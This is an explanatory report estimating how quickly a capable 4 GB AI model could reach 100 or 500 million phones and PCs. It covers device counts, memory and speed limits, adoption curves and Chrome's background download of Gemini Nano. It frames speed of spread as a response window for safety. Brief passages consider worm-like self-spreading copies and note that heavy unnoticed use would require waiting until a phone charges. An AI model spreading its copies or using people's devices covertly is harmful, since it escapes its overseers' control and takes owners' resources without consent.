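# How fast a capable small AI model could spread across hundreds of millions of devices

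## What is being estimated and why it matters

Hundreds of millions of phones and personal computers contain a chip that can run a small artificial intelligence (AI) model and is idle for most of the day. Small models already transcribe speech, summarise messages and answer simple questions without contacting a data centre, but they are much weaker than the models that companies run on their own servers. Suppose a developer publishes a 4-gigabyte (GB) file today containing a model far more capable than anything a phone has run before. This report estimates when 100 million devices would have a copy, and when 500 million would.

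No such release has happened, so any estimate has to come from events that partly resemble it, such as phone updates, security patches, computer worms and popular downloads.

The speed of spread matters because it determines the response window, the time from the first sign of a problem until a chosen number of devices have the model. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model can switch it off on its own servers, but not on other people's machines. If 100 million copies take a month to spread, there is time to investigate a report and warn people, but if they take an afternoon, there is little time to do either.

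### From parameters to gigabytes

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is good. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

The size of the file follows from how many parameters there are and how precisely the developer stores each one:

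file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 4 GB at 4 bits. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits, called quantization, can reduce quality. Google offers versions of its open-weight Gemma 4 models that were trained with simulated rounding, and reports that they perform almost as well as the high-precision originals.

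One member of that family, Gemma 4 E4B, closely matches this calculation. *Primers • Gemma 4*, a technical guide to the family, lists it with 4.5 billion "effective" parameters and 8 billion in total. The difference comes from large tables that, according to Google's documentation, are used only for quick lookups. They add little computation but take up memory, so the total determines the model's size. Google says loading the model takes 17.9 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 8.9 GB at 8 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits, including a 20 percent allowance for overhead. (At 4 bits, 8 billion parameters take up 4 billion bytes, which is about 3.7 GB if a gigabyte means 2<sup>30</sup> bytes. Adding 20 percent gives 4.5 GB.) A version for phones, which stores some layers at only 2 bits, needs 2.5 GB.

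Running a model takes more memory than storing it, because the device also has to hold data about the text the model is working on. UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 2.4 GB for the weights of an older 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A text of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) adds 0.4 GB, while one of 128,000 tokens adds 11.6 GB. A phone may therefore be able to store the model and run it well on short questions, but fail on a long document.

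The model often runs on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip or part of a chip built to run AI models at low power. On a desktop computer, a graphics processor (GPU) can run it faster but uses more electricity. The estimate is sensitive to how many devices have sufficient hardware.

### The hardware overhang argument

Concern about idle chips predates the NPU. In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg spoke at a philosophy conference in Munich about the familiar forecast that cheap processing power would lead to human-level AI. According to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), the forecast was that hardware would exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades, the software would follow within about two more, and human-level AI would exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if software turned out to be the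 bottleneck.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their answer the next day. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough, and by the time someone finds the missing idea, the world will own far more computing power than one such program needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". Its owners could run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions. A later breakthrough would therefore have more abrupt effects.

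AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does, so a great many systems probably follow soon after the first. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, emphasizes algorithms. A new method may use existing machines far more efficiently than the old one, and people could then copy the resulting AI onto countless computers.

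Applied to phones and personal computers, the argument needs four premises:

1. A much more capable model can fit into a few gigabytes and run at a useful speed on a consumer chip.
2. Enough such chips are already in people's hands, with time to spare.
3. The weights become available outside the company that made them, or the company itself sends them out.
4. The file reaches the devices faster than anyone can react.

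Ordinary progress lends the first premise some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that a single top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that developers of small models tend to tune them for particular tests, so the true lag may be longer. Such a GPU is also a much larger machine than a phone, with 32 GB of dedicated memory. A steady lag also differs from an overhang, because if small models improve a little every month, each release adds a little to what devices can do, and people get some warning from the larger models that came first.

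Some researchers defend a stronger version of the premise. They believe that today's language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that a better one would need so little computing power that a gaming PC could match a human expert at human speed. Their argument rests on the brain, which shows that some physical system can do this without a data centre. Nobody knows how many gigabytes the brain's memory would fill. If it has 100 trillion connections and each is equivalent to one 8-bit parameter, the file would be 100 terabytes, which is 25,000 times the size of the one in the question and too large for any phone. But many connections may store very little, or store the same thing as their neighbours. If everything a person has learned amounts to 100 billion bits, the file would be 12.5 GB, which a good laptop can hold. Nobody has built the algorithm, and it might run poorly on existing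 chips, since engineers designed NPUs around the arithmetic of current models.

The third premise needs less speculation. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A report from the same month, listed under Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes researchers using an open-weight model to turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Most of the models in these comparisons are far too big for a phone, but they show that developers publish weights with abilities that a defender would want time to prepare for.

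Some people have also concluded from the overhang argument that AI developers should hurry. They reason that if the best models always need most of the world's computing power, no surplus builds up and change stays gradual. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, a companion to their 2025 book. They reply that an AI that fills much of the world's hardware might soon discover algorithms that let a thousand better ones run on the same machines. And if training a model takes more computing power than running it, hardware is freed for copies when training ends. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the argument for hurrying in 2023 and then set about building far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as evidence that the argument was an excuse.

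The argument for developing AI quickly may or may not hold for data centres, but it has little force for phones. People buy phones to take photographs and send messages, so phone chips accumulate however fast AI companies move.

The fourth premise has had the least attention. Sandberg wrote of running many copies "immediately afterwards", which is nearly true for a company with its own data centre, because one operator controls all the machines. But phones and personal computers have hundreds of millions of owners, and a released file may take hours or years to reach their devices, depending on who sends it and who has to agree.

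### From release to use

A model passes through five stages on its way to doing anything on a device.

- **Eligibility.** The device has enough memory, free storage and software support to run the model. Eligible devices are a part of the installed base, which is all devices of a given kind in use.
- **Delivery.** The complete file arrives on the device.
- **Installation.** The operating system or an application checks the file and puts it where programs can find it.
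- **Activation.** A program loads the model and makes it available. This may depend on a setting, the user's country or a later decision by the vendor.
- **Use.** A person or another program gives the model work to do.

Each stage loses some devices. If nine in ten get through each of the last three stages, 100 million delivered files lead to about 73 million devices on which the model does some work. Published figures also tend to count different stages. A download counter records deliveries, sometimes several for one device, while a count of active users records use. Spread here means reach, the share of eligible devices that have the file at a given time. Reach is the right measure for the response window because someone can activate a file already on the disk without another transfer, although it does not show how many devices use the model.

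Two of the three routes by which the file can reach a device are pushed delivery and chosen download. In pushed delivery, a vendor sends the file through its update channel without the owner asking for it. A single company can start or halt this. Vendors often release to a small share of devices first, then to more if no fault appears. A chosen download requires a separate decision from every owner, so it depends on news, recommendations and patience. These owners usually intend to use what they download, so fewer of them drop out at later stages.

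Self-spreading code can spread without the consent of a device's vendor or owner. The standard example is a worm, a program that breaks into a machine through a security flaw, copies itself there and uses that machine to attack others. A worm can infect only machines with that flaw, and one of several gigabytes would spread far more slowly than one of a few hundred bytes.

### The formula and a worked example

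For all three routes the number of devices with the file after t days is

devices reached = eligible devices × ceiling × F(t)

Reach levels off at a ceiling because some devices never receive the file. Their disks are full, their owners have turned updates off, or they sit unused in a drawer. F(t) is the share of that ceiling reached by day t, and it rises from at or near zero towards one.

Two shapes of F(t) cover most cases. In the simpler one, every device still without the file has the same chance of getting it on any given day, whatever other devices do:

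F(t) = 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>

Here k is the daily rate. With k = 0.1, a little under a tenth of the remaining devices receive the file each day. The curve is steepest at the start and flattens as fewer devices remain. This curve suits pushed delivery, where each device checks for updates on its own schedule. A staged rollout doesn't follow it, because the vendor keeps the rate low at first and raises it later.

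The other shape describes spread by imitation or infection, in which devices that already have the file cause others to get it. Growth then depends both on how many have it and on how many do not:

F(t) = F₀e<sup>rt</sup> ÷ (1 − F₀ + F₀e<sup>rt</sup>)

F₀ is the starting share and r is the early growth rate. The curve is S-shaped, with growth that is slow while few devices have the file, fastest when the share reaches half its ceiling, and slow again near the end. Worms and downloads that people choose and spread by word of mouth both tend to follow this curve.

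This example uses 800 million eligible devices and a ceiling of 80 percent, so at most 640 million ever get the file. In the first curve, k is 0.1 per day. In the S-shaped curve, r is 0.5 per day and 640,000 devices have the file at the start. These values are for illustration only.

| Days after release | Simple curve, millions of devices | S-shaped curve, millions of devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 1 |
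| 5 | 252 | 8 |
| 10 | 405 | 83 |
| 15 | 497 | 412 |
| 20 | 553 | 612 |

On the simple curve, the file reaches 100 million devices after 1.7 days and 500 million after 15.2. On the S-shaped curve, it takes 10.4 and 16.4 days. The times to 500 million are similar, but the two cases would look very different to anyone trying to respond. Suppose the first sign of trouble comes on day 5. On the simple curve, about 250 million devices already have the file, and it passed 100 million three days earlier. On the S-shaped curve, there are still more than five days before it reaches 100 million, though the 8 million copies that exist by then might not seem urgent.

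Time to half is the number of days from release until reach is 50 percent. It is 9.8 days on the simple curve and 14.8 on the other. Half here means half of all eligible devices, 400 million in this example, not half of the ceiling. If the ceiling is below 50 percent, reach never gets to half.

The two targets also respond differently to a change in the assumptions. If the ceiling falls from 80 to 60 percent under the simple curve, reaching 100 million devices takes 2.3 days instead of 1.7. Reaching 500 million becomes impossible at any rollout speed, because only 480 million devices will ever take the file. Cutting the eligible devices from 800 to 600 million has the same effect.

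## How many devices could run a small model, and how well

In the worked example, cutting the number of eligible devices from 800 million to 600 million made it impossible to reach 500 million copies. Nobody publishes a count of eligible devices. Chip makers, phone makers and market analysts publish related numbers, but most are too high for this purpose because they include products that are no longer in use, have too little memory, or have AI features that run on a company's servers.

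### What the published counts cover

Intel had shipped nearly 100 million processors for "AI PCs" by the end of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Intel says it has shipped nearly 100 million AI PC processors*. An AI PC is usually a computer with a neural processing unit (NPU). Some of those processors are in computers that haven't been sold or have already been thrown away.

NPUs also differ in power, which chip makers rate in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) lists the NPU in Intel's Lunar Lake chips at up to 48 TOPS, three times the previous generation, which puts the older one at about 16. Microsoft requires 40 for a computer to carry its Copilot+ label. Intel's 100 million includes both generations, so some of those processors fall far below Microsoft's threshold.

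Counterpoint Research forecast that "AI-advanced" PCs would make up about 59 percent of worldwide shipments in 2026, up from 39 percent in 2025. These are shares of new PCs, and most computers in use are older. If manufacturers ship 250 million PCs a year, about 245 million AI-advanced PCs would ship over the two years. Gaming PCs add an unknown number. Nvidia said in January 2024 that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had one of its RTX graphics cards, but a recent gaming laptop may have both an RTX card and an NPU, so the two counts may overlap.

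Samsung's number is much larger. The head of its mobile business forecast that Galaxy AI would be available on 800 million devices by the end of 2026 (Farooqui, 2026, *Galaxy AI will be available on 800 million devices*). Galaxy AI is a brand name for a set of features, some of which run on the phone and some on remote servers. A phone that sends a photograph to a data centre for editing counts towards the 800 million even if it has too little memory for a language model.

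Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices in November 2026, its chief executive confirmed in AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026). That figure counts devices in use, but it includes every kind of Apple product and many old phones. Apple doesn't publish how many support Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. *AI-Capable iPhones Reach New Shipment Record But Cannot Realize Their Full Potential* (Sohail, 2026) describes record shipments of iPhones that can run generative AI, but these are again sales, not devices in use. Every iPhone model introduced since September 2024 supports Apple Intelligence, as do the Pro models of 2023. At roughly 200 million iPhones a year, about 400 million that support it would be in use by the end of 2026.

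### Memory and storage

Supporting a vendor's AI features requires less of a device than running a 4 GB model. According to aiworld.eu, Apple's 2025 technical report describes an on-device model with 3 billion parameters, trained to be stored at 2 bits each. Its weights take up about 0.75 GB, less than a fifth of the size of the 4 GB model.

Too little memory rules out more devices than any other limit. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), published in August by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compared 41 compressed models small enough to fit in 8 GB. Only 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro, one of the best-equipped phones on sale. The smallest models used 0.4 GB of memory. Two models with 9 billion parameters used the most, 6.9 GB, which left little room on a 12 GB phone for the operating system and other apps.

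A device with 8 GB of memory is a borderline case. In *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models*, Prieto and Abad (2025) tested models on a small Nvidia computer with 8 GB. The computer could run 8-billion-parameter models at 4 bits, which take up about 4 GB, but could not hold a 14-billion-parameter one. It was running little else, whereas an iPhone 16 Pro, which also has 8 GB, has to keep messages, maps and a camera ready too.

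Storage is a smaller obstacle, though it is growing. *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple Intelligence needs almost twice as much space on the newest iPhones under iOS 27, which Apple released in September 2026. A phone that already holds one vendor's models has less space for another's, and an owner with a full phone has to delete something before adding a model.

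### Why NPUs are not interchangeable

A model that runs on one NPU may not run on another, whereas a program written for one Intel processor will usually run on the next. Each NPU maker supports its own list of mathematical operations and number formats, and supplies its own software for converting models to run on its chips. If a model uses an unsupported operation, either the conversion fails or the software runs that part on the main processor (CPU), and moving data back and forth slows the model down.

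Baltieri and Peruzzi ran twelve image-recognition models on several of these chips, and four failed on the Hailo-8, an NPU for cameras and industrial machines. They report that the same model can fail to compile on one NPU, run unoptimised on another and come close to full speed on a third, depending on how a developer has prepared it. Their results don't cover language models, and they had not yet benchmarked the Intel and AMD chips found in consumer laptops.

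*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured five language models on four phones, using five software packages and more than 400 configurations. All four phones had Qualcomm chips, which the researchers chose partly because their NPUs had the broadest software support. Even so, the choice of software made a tenfold difference in speed. On one phone, Qualcomm's own package read a prompt at 1,464 tokens per second, while the popular open-source program llama.cpp reached 115 with the same model on the same NPU. Llama.cpp used only the NPU's vector unit and left its far more powerful matrix unit idle.

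Two of the five models produced nonsense when llama.cpp ran them on the NPU. Cai and colleagues scored the output by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about 14 on the CPU and over 1,000 on the NPU, using the same weights. The researchers traced the failure to a faulty memory read.

A new model would therefore not run on hundreds of millions of NPUs on the day of its release unless its developer had prepared and tested a version for each major chip. But it could still run on ordinary CPUs and graphics processors, which accept almost any model through general-purpose software and are often good enough. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, tested an iPhone 16 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, and on both phones the software used the graphics processor rather than the NPU. Counting NPUs is a poor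 way to count eligible devices, because it includes phones that have an NPU but too little memory and leaves out older computers that have plenty of memory but no NPU.

### An estimate of eligible devices

The estimate below multiplies the published device counts by a low and a high estimate of the share with enough memory, free storage and working software. The low shares are meant to cover phones with at least 12 GB of memory, and the high shares add most phones with 8 GB. The count of other smartphones is the world total of 4.5 billion from Jarich's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?* minus the Apple and Samsung devices. The figure of 300 million PCs allows for some PCs having both an NPU and a gaming card.

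| Group | In use, millions | Low estimate, millions | High estimate, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones that support Apple Intelligence | 400 | 100 (25%) | 360 (90%) |
| Samsung devices with Galaxy AI | 800 | 120 (15%) | 400 (50%) |
| Other smartphones | 3,300 | 99 (3%) | 330 (10%) |
| PCs with a recent NPU or gaming card | 300 | 180 (60%) | 270 (90%) |
| Total | 4,800 | 499 | 1,360 |

The percentages are assumptions, and the true total could lie outside the range. Including older PCs with 16 GB of memory and Apple's tablets would raise the total. It would be lower for a developer who supported only one operating system. Some vendors also set their own hardware tests, as Google does for its Chrome browser, and a strict test can exclude machines that could run the model.

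The 800 million in the worked example is near the middle of this range. It is 1.6 times the low total, and the high total is 1.7 times that 800 million. At the low end, reaching 500 million copies would require nearly every eligible device to take the file, which never happens. Reaching 100 million copies is possible throughout the range.

### The speed limit for generating text

A language model first reads the prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising* (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025) explains that the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so reading speed depends on how much arithmetic the chip can do. Each token of the answer depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, and it spends most of its time waiting for them.

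This sets a limit that no amount of extra arithmetic can lift. If a chip can read B gigabytes per second from memory and has to read M gigabytes for each token, then each token takes at least M ÷ B seconds, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Cai and colleagues measured a memory bandwidth of 57 to 60 GB per second for the CPU and graphics processor of a Xiaomi 15, a high-end phone from 2024. The chip has to read all of a model's weights to generate each token, so with 4 GB of weights the limit is 60 ÷ 4 = 15 tokens per second. Long conversations lower the limit because the chip also has to read its stored data about the text so far. If that data takes up 0.4 GB, the limit falls to 13.6 tokens per second.

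Measurements come close to this. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has slightly less than 4 GB of weights, and it generated 13.2 tokens per second on the Xiaomi 15's CPU. Models of this size generated between 5 and 17 tokens per second across all four phones and all the software.

The NPU in the same phone can read only 39.7 GB per second directly, which would allow about 10 tokens per second. Copying data into a small, fast memory on the chip first raises the limit to 74 GB per second, but this method is hard to program. Qualcomm's software reached 13.6 tokens per second on this NPU, so it presumably used the second method. For smaller models, the CPU usually generated text faster than the NPU and often used less energy per token.

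NPUs read prompts much faster than CPUs do. On a OnePlus 15, Qualcomm's software read prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model at 1,411 tokens per second on the NPU, compared with 59 for llama.cpp on the CPU. At those rates, an 8,000-token document would take about 6 seconds on the NPU and more than two minutes on the CPU. To reach that speed, Qualcomm's software also had to round the model's intermediate results, which made its predictions somewhat worse.

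Phones generate text slowly, but this slowness is not inherent to NPUs. Prieto and Abad gave a specialised NPU and an Nvidia graphics processor the same memory bandwidth, 102 GB per second, and the NPU generated text more than 50 percent faster because it made better use of that bandwidth. CPUs reached about half the speed of the graphics processor.

Fifteen tokens per second is about eleven words per second, which is faster than most people read. That is fast enough for a chat, but many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model needs 5,000 tokens to solve a problem, a phone running at this speed would take about five and a half minutes.

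Developers can raise the limit by reducing how much data the chip reads for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides its weights into groups and uses only some of them at a time. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, one such model in the Artificial Analysis comparison, has roughly 8 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the chip reads about 0.5 GB per token instead of 4 GB, and the limit at 60 GB per second rises to 120 tokens per second. On the iPhone 17 Pro, this model read a prompt of 1,024 tokens and wrote 256 in 5.7 seconds, while the 9-billion-parameter models took more than 25 seconds. All 8 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, so the design doesn't increase the number of devices that can run the model.

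### Battery, heat and what "idle" means

Most published speeds come from cool, idle phones. Cai and colleagues cooled each phone below 28°C, turned off its screen and network connection, and ran short tests. Tummalapalli and colleagues instead ran a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters on each device and gave it the same essay question 20 times, with a one-second pause between answers.

The iPhone 16 Pro began at 40 tokens per second, slowed to about 25 by the third answer as it warmed up, and finished at 23.7, a loss of more than 40 percent. The Galaxy S24 Ultra fell from a peak of 12 tokens per second to about 10. Its screen was off, and the researchers had chosen settings to limit heat because the phone had forced its graphics processor down to its lowest speed in earlier runs. They tested only one phone of each model.

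The iPhone's battery lost 5 percent of its charge in about 11 minutes of generating text. At that rate a full charge would last under four hours, and an owner would notice. To use a phone heavily without attracting attention, a program would have to wait until the phone was plugged in.

"Idle" can mean several things. A phone in a pocket has an idle chip, but using it drains the battery. During a video call, the NPU may be idle while the memory is full. A phone charging on a bedside table comes closest to having spare capacity, but it still gets hot, and its operating system may stop background programs. If heat slows it by 40 percent, as it did the iPhone, a 4 GB model would generate about 9 tokens per second, or 260,000 tokens over eight hours, roughly the text of two novels.

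It is also uncertain how much of the day AI chips sit idle. Tom Petersen of Intel told reporters that the company does not collect data on how people use its processors, and compared NPUs to the floating-point units that sat unused in PCs for decades before software routinely used them.

None of this slows the spread of the file. Battery and heat matter for what the copies could do once they had arrived.

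### Comparison with data centres

Petersen also added up the ratings of all of Intel's AI PC processors and got 4 billion TOPS, an average of 40 TOPS for each of 100 million processors. The older NPUs are rated at around 16 TOPS, so the total probably includes the graphics processors and CPUs on the same chips.

Jarich, who heads the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, made a similar calculation for phones. Five billion smartphones at 40 TOPS each, the rating of the best phone chips, would provide 200 billion TOPS, as much as 50 million data-centre processors rated at 4,000 TOPS each. He presented this as a thought experiment and pointed out that very few phones have such chips, and that phones and data-centre processors suit different tasks.

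In January 2026, Epoch AI counted data-centre computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI processor of 2023), which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. If all AI chips followed that trend, the total would exceed 30 million H100 equivalents by December 2026.

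At 4,000 TOPS each, 15 million H100s provide 60 billion TOPS, less than a third of Jarich's total for phones. So the world's phones appear to have more AI computing power than its data centres. But counting only 800 million eligible devices, instead of his 5 billion phones, reduces his total to 32 billion TOPS, about half the data-centre total.

Ratings in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) are misleading because they describe a peak that language models seldom approach. Cai and colleagues measured about 16 TOPS on the Xiaomi 15's NPU, while Tummalapalli and colleagues list the NPU of the previous Qualcomm generation at 45. Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested the Hailo-10H, a small add-on NPU rated at 40 TOPS. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 3 billion operations per token, so 40 TOPS would in theory allow 13,000 tokens per second. The Hailo-10H generated 6.9 tokens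 per second because its memory could not supply the weights any faster. That result is close to the manufacturer's figure for this model.

Tokens per second give a fairer comparison. With a 4 GB model, 800 million devices at the phone limit of 15 tokens per second would generate 12 billion tokens per second. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB per second from memory, which allows about 840 tokens per second if it serves one user. Fifteen million H100s would generate 12.6 billion tokens per second, almost the same as the phones.

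But an H100 in a data centre can read the weights once and use them to write the next token for dozens of people. With 50 users, the limit rises to about 42,000 tokens per second for each processor and 630 billion for all 15 million. The 800 million devices would then write about 2 percent as many tokens as the data centres. The OnePlus 15's chip used 0.44 joules per token with the 7-billion-parameter model, or about 6 watts while writing. Running the model on all 800 million devices at that power would take about 5 gigawatts, half as much as the data centres in Epoch's count.

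The overhang argument is about surplus computing power, and on these figures phones add little to what data centres already have. Phones also can't easily be combined to run one large job, because each has little memory and a slow connection to the others. Phones and PCs do, however, add a very large number of separate copies of the model.

### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card could run models that trail the best ones by 6 to 12 months. By the end of October 2026, it listed newer estimates for open-weight models of any size, but none for models that fit on consumer hardware. In its summary of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that any new capability was likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, and that models which run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. The claim about billions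 of people goes well beyond the evidence, since few people own the card in the estimate.

Phones are further behind. One way to measure the lag is to find when the best models first matched a phone-sized model's test score. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67 percent in Artificial Analysis's August 2026 comparison. In the table Epoch AI published with its 2025 estimate, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 62 percent in September 2024 and o1 scored 75 percent that December. The lag is therefore 21 to 23 months, or a little less counting back from the small model's release. The best 9-billion-parameter model scored 79 percent, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 18 months earlier.

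How far small models lag behind the best ones depends heavily on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, 11 months after o1-mini reached a similar score. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored only 52 percent, which the best models had passed by February 2024, at least 17 months earlier. This difference fits Epoch's caveat about tuning for particular tests. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which is close in size to the file in question, scored 69 percent on MMLU-Pro when it came out in April 2026, about two years after Claude 3 Opus scored 70 percent.

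A lag of one to two years is a reasonable summary of these tests, but it overstates how well phones do in two ways. The first is that phones write slowly. Nanbeige4.2-3B shared the top average score of 63 in the Artificial Analysis comparison, which allowed long answers, but it writes only 14 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. When Artificial Analysis cut off every answer after one minute, the model's score fell to 18 because most of its reasoning never finished. The mixture-of-experts model LFM2.5-8B-A1B scored highest under that limit, with 47.

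The second is the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis left out the long, multi-step tasks that companies now use to compare their strongest models, because small models rarely finish them and score close to zero. Small models also store far fewer facts. The best of them got 15 percent of the facts right in one test, and some guessed far more often than they declined to answer. Web search can supply missing facts, but nothing comparable keeps a small model on track through a long task.

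If phones trailed the best public models by two years on every kind of task, they would match today's best at the end of 2028. The release considered here would have to come well before then, and the clearest sign that it had would be the ability to complete long tasks.

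## Google Chrome's delivery of a 4 GB language model

Google's Chrome browser already downloads Gemini Nano, a small language model of about 4 GB, to desktop computers that pass a hardware test. The download runs in the background, often without the owner asking for it. This is the closest real case to the release considered here. The main difference is that Gemini Nano does routine tasks such as summarising web pages, and Google has had little reason to distribute it quickly.

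Google announced in 2024 that it would bring the model to Chrome, according to 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*. By February 2025, Tom (2025), a member of Chrome's developer preview group, was explaining in *Checking storage use* where to find the model's file, weights.bin, in the experimental version of the browser. Many users first heard of the file in May 2026, when Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher who writes as That Privacy Guy, published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*.

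### How the file reaches a computer

Before downloading the model, Chrome runs a short graphics program to estimate how fast the computer's graphics processor is, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Depending on the result, it picks a larger version of the model, with for example 4 billion parameters, or a smaller one with 2 billion. A computer with a weak graphics processor can still run the model on its main processor if it meets separate requirements. If it fails those too, Chrome doesn't download the model.

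In August 2026 Google's help page also listed about 20 GB of free disk space, an unmetered internet connection and "sufficient device performance", which it didn't define, as requirements, according to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026). Google confirmed that the installed models take up only about 4 GB, a fifth of the required space. An earlier version of Google's *Prompt API*, a guide for web developers, gave more specific hardware requirements. The computer needed more than 4 GB of graphics memory and had to run Windows 10 or 11, macOS 13 or later, Linux, or ChromeOS on a Chromebook Plus. Phones were not supported. Neither list includes an NPU, so an old gaming PC can qualify when a new "AI PC" with a nearly full disk does not.

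According to Google, the download usually starts when a web page or browser feature first calls on the model. Hanff found another trigger in the settings that Chrome takes from Google's variations server, which turns features on in some copies of the browser and leaves them off in others. In his copy, a setting named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload was on, which lets Chrome fetch the model before anyone has used it. Google explains on its help page that features that need the model then "stay ready for use", and the tutorial *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome* repeats this wording.

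Google has never turned on delivery of the 4 GB model for every Chrome user. It told the technology site Ars Technica that whether a computer receives the model depends on factors including its hardware, account features and whether the user has visited a website that uses the model. A reader quoted the Ars Technica passage in the forum thread *Chrome browser installs 4GB AI model w/o consent?*.

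On Hanff's Mac, an updater that runs every hour had already fetched a 7 MB control file with the details Chrome needs to find the weights. Chrome itself then downloads the weights from Google's servers. If the connection drops, the download later resumes where it stopped. If the user closes the browser, the download resumes the next time Chrome starts, if that is within 30 days. A separate Chrome process unpacks the finished download in a temporary folder, and Chrome then moves the model to its permanent location.

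Chrome deletes the model when free disk space falls below a threshold, or when the computer has failed other eligibility conditions for 30 days. Google says Chrome then waits until a program next tries to use the model before downloading it again.

Deleting the file by hand does not prevent Chrome from downloading it again, according to Google's help page. In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, a reporter removed the folder from a Mac and the file was back several minutes later. Android Authority reports that it returns when the user restarts the browser. To keep the model off the device, the user has to turn off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings.

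### An untouched browser profile in April 2026

Hanff found the file by accident. On 23 April 2026 he created a new Chrome profile, the folder in which the browser keeps one user's data, for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A script opened each site, waited five minutes and moved on. Nobody used a keyboard or mouse in that profile. On 29 April, during a routine clean-up, he noticed that the profile had grown by 4 GB.

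macOS keeps its own log of changes to files, which Chrome cannot edit, and Hanff used it to reconstruct the installation. All of it took place on 24 April, one day after he created the profile.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:38:54 | Chrome creates a folder for the model |
| 16:47:22 | Chrome starts unpacking the model, along with a security update and other browser data |
| 16:53:22 | Chrome moves the model into its folder and registers four smaller models that work with it |

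The whole process took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. If the download fitted into the first 8 minutes and 28 seconds, the connection averaged about 63 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for home broadband. At 10 megabits per second, the same 4 GB would take 53 minutes. The log doesn't record network traffic, only files, so the download could have begun earlier. Chrome's own records list the same model version as the log and show that Chrome ran the model once to check it.

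Hanff presents good evidence that a 4 GB language model can arrive on a computer, ready to run, without any action by its owner, but weaker evidence about why the download started. Google notes that a web page can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available, if this happens soon after a new profile first starts and Chrome's scam detection is active. Hanff's script was visiting 100 websites with a new profile, so one of them may have done this. The background-download setting was also on, and it could have started the download without a website triggering it.

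His computer was also better equipped than most, and its internet connection was evidently good. Chrome recorded 36 GB of graphics memory, which a recent Mac shares with the rest of the system. Fifteen minutes is realistic for a machine like this, but many eligible computers would take longer.

The model's version number was 2025.8.8.1141. If the first three numbers are a date, Google had finished this version in August 2025, more than eight months before Hanff's profile received it. The one-day delay would then be the time a new profile took to pick up an existing model. The curve F(t) describes how quickly existing users receive a new model, and a single profile created long after the release cannot show that.

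Others who looked for the file got mixed results. The Engadget reporter found it on one Mac but not on a second, and a coworker's laptop didn't have it either. On the reporter's personal laptop, it appeared shortly after an update to Chrome 148. The German technology site heise online found no copy on any of the Chrome 148 systems it tested and could not reproduce a general, unprompted download (*Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome*). In August 2026, Chipp.in also found no copy on a test machine with the on-device AI setting turned on.

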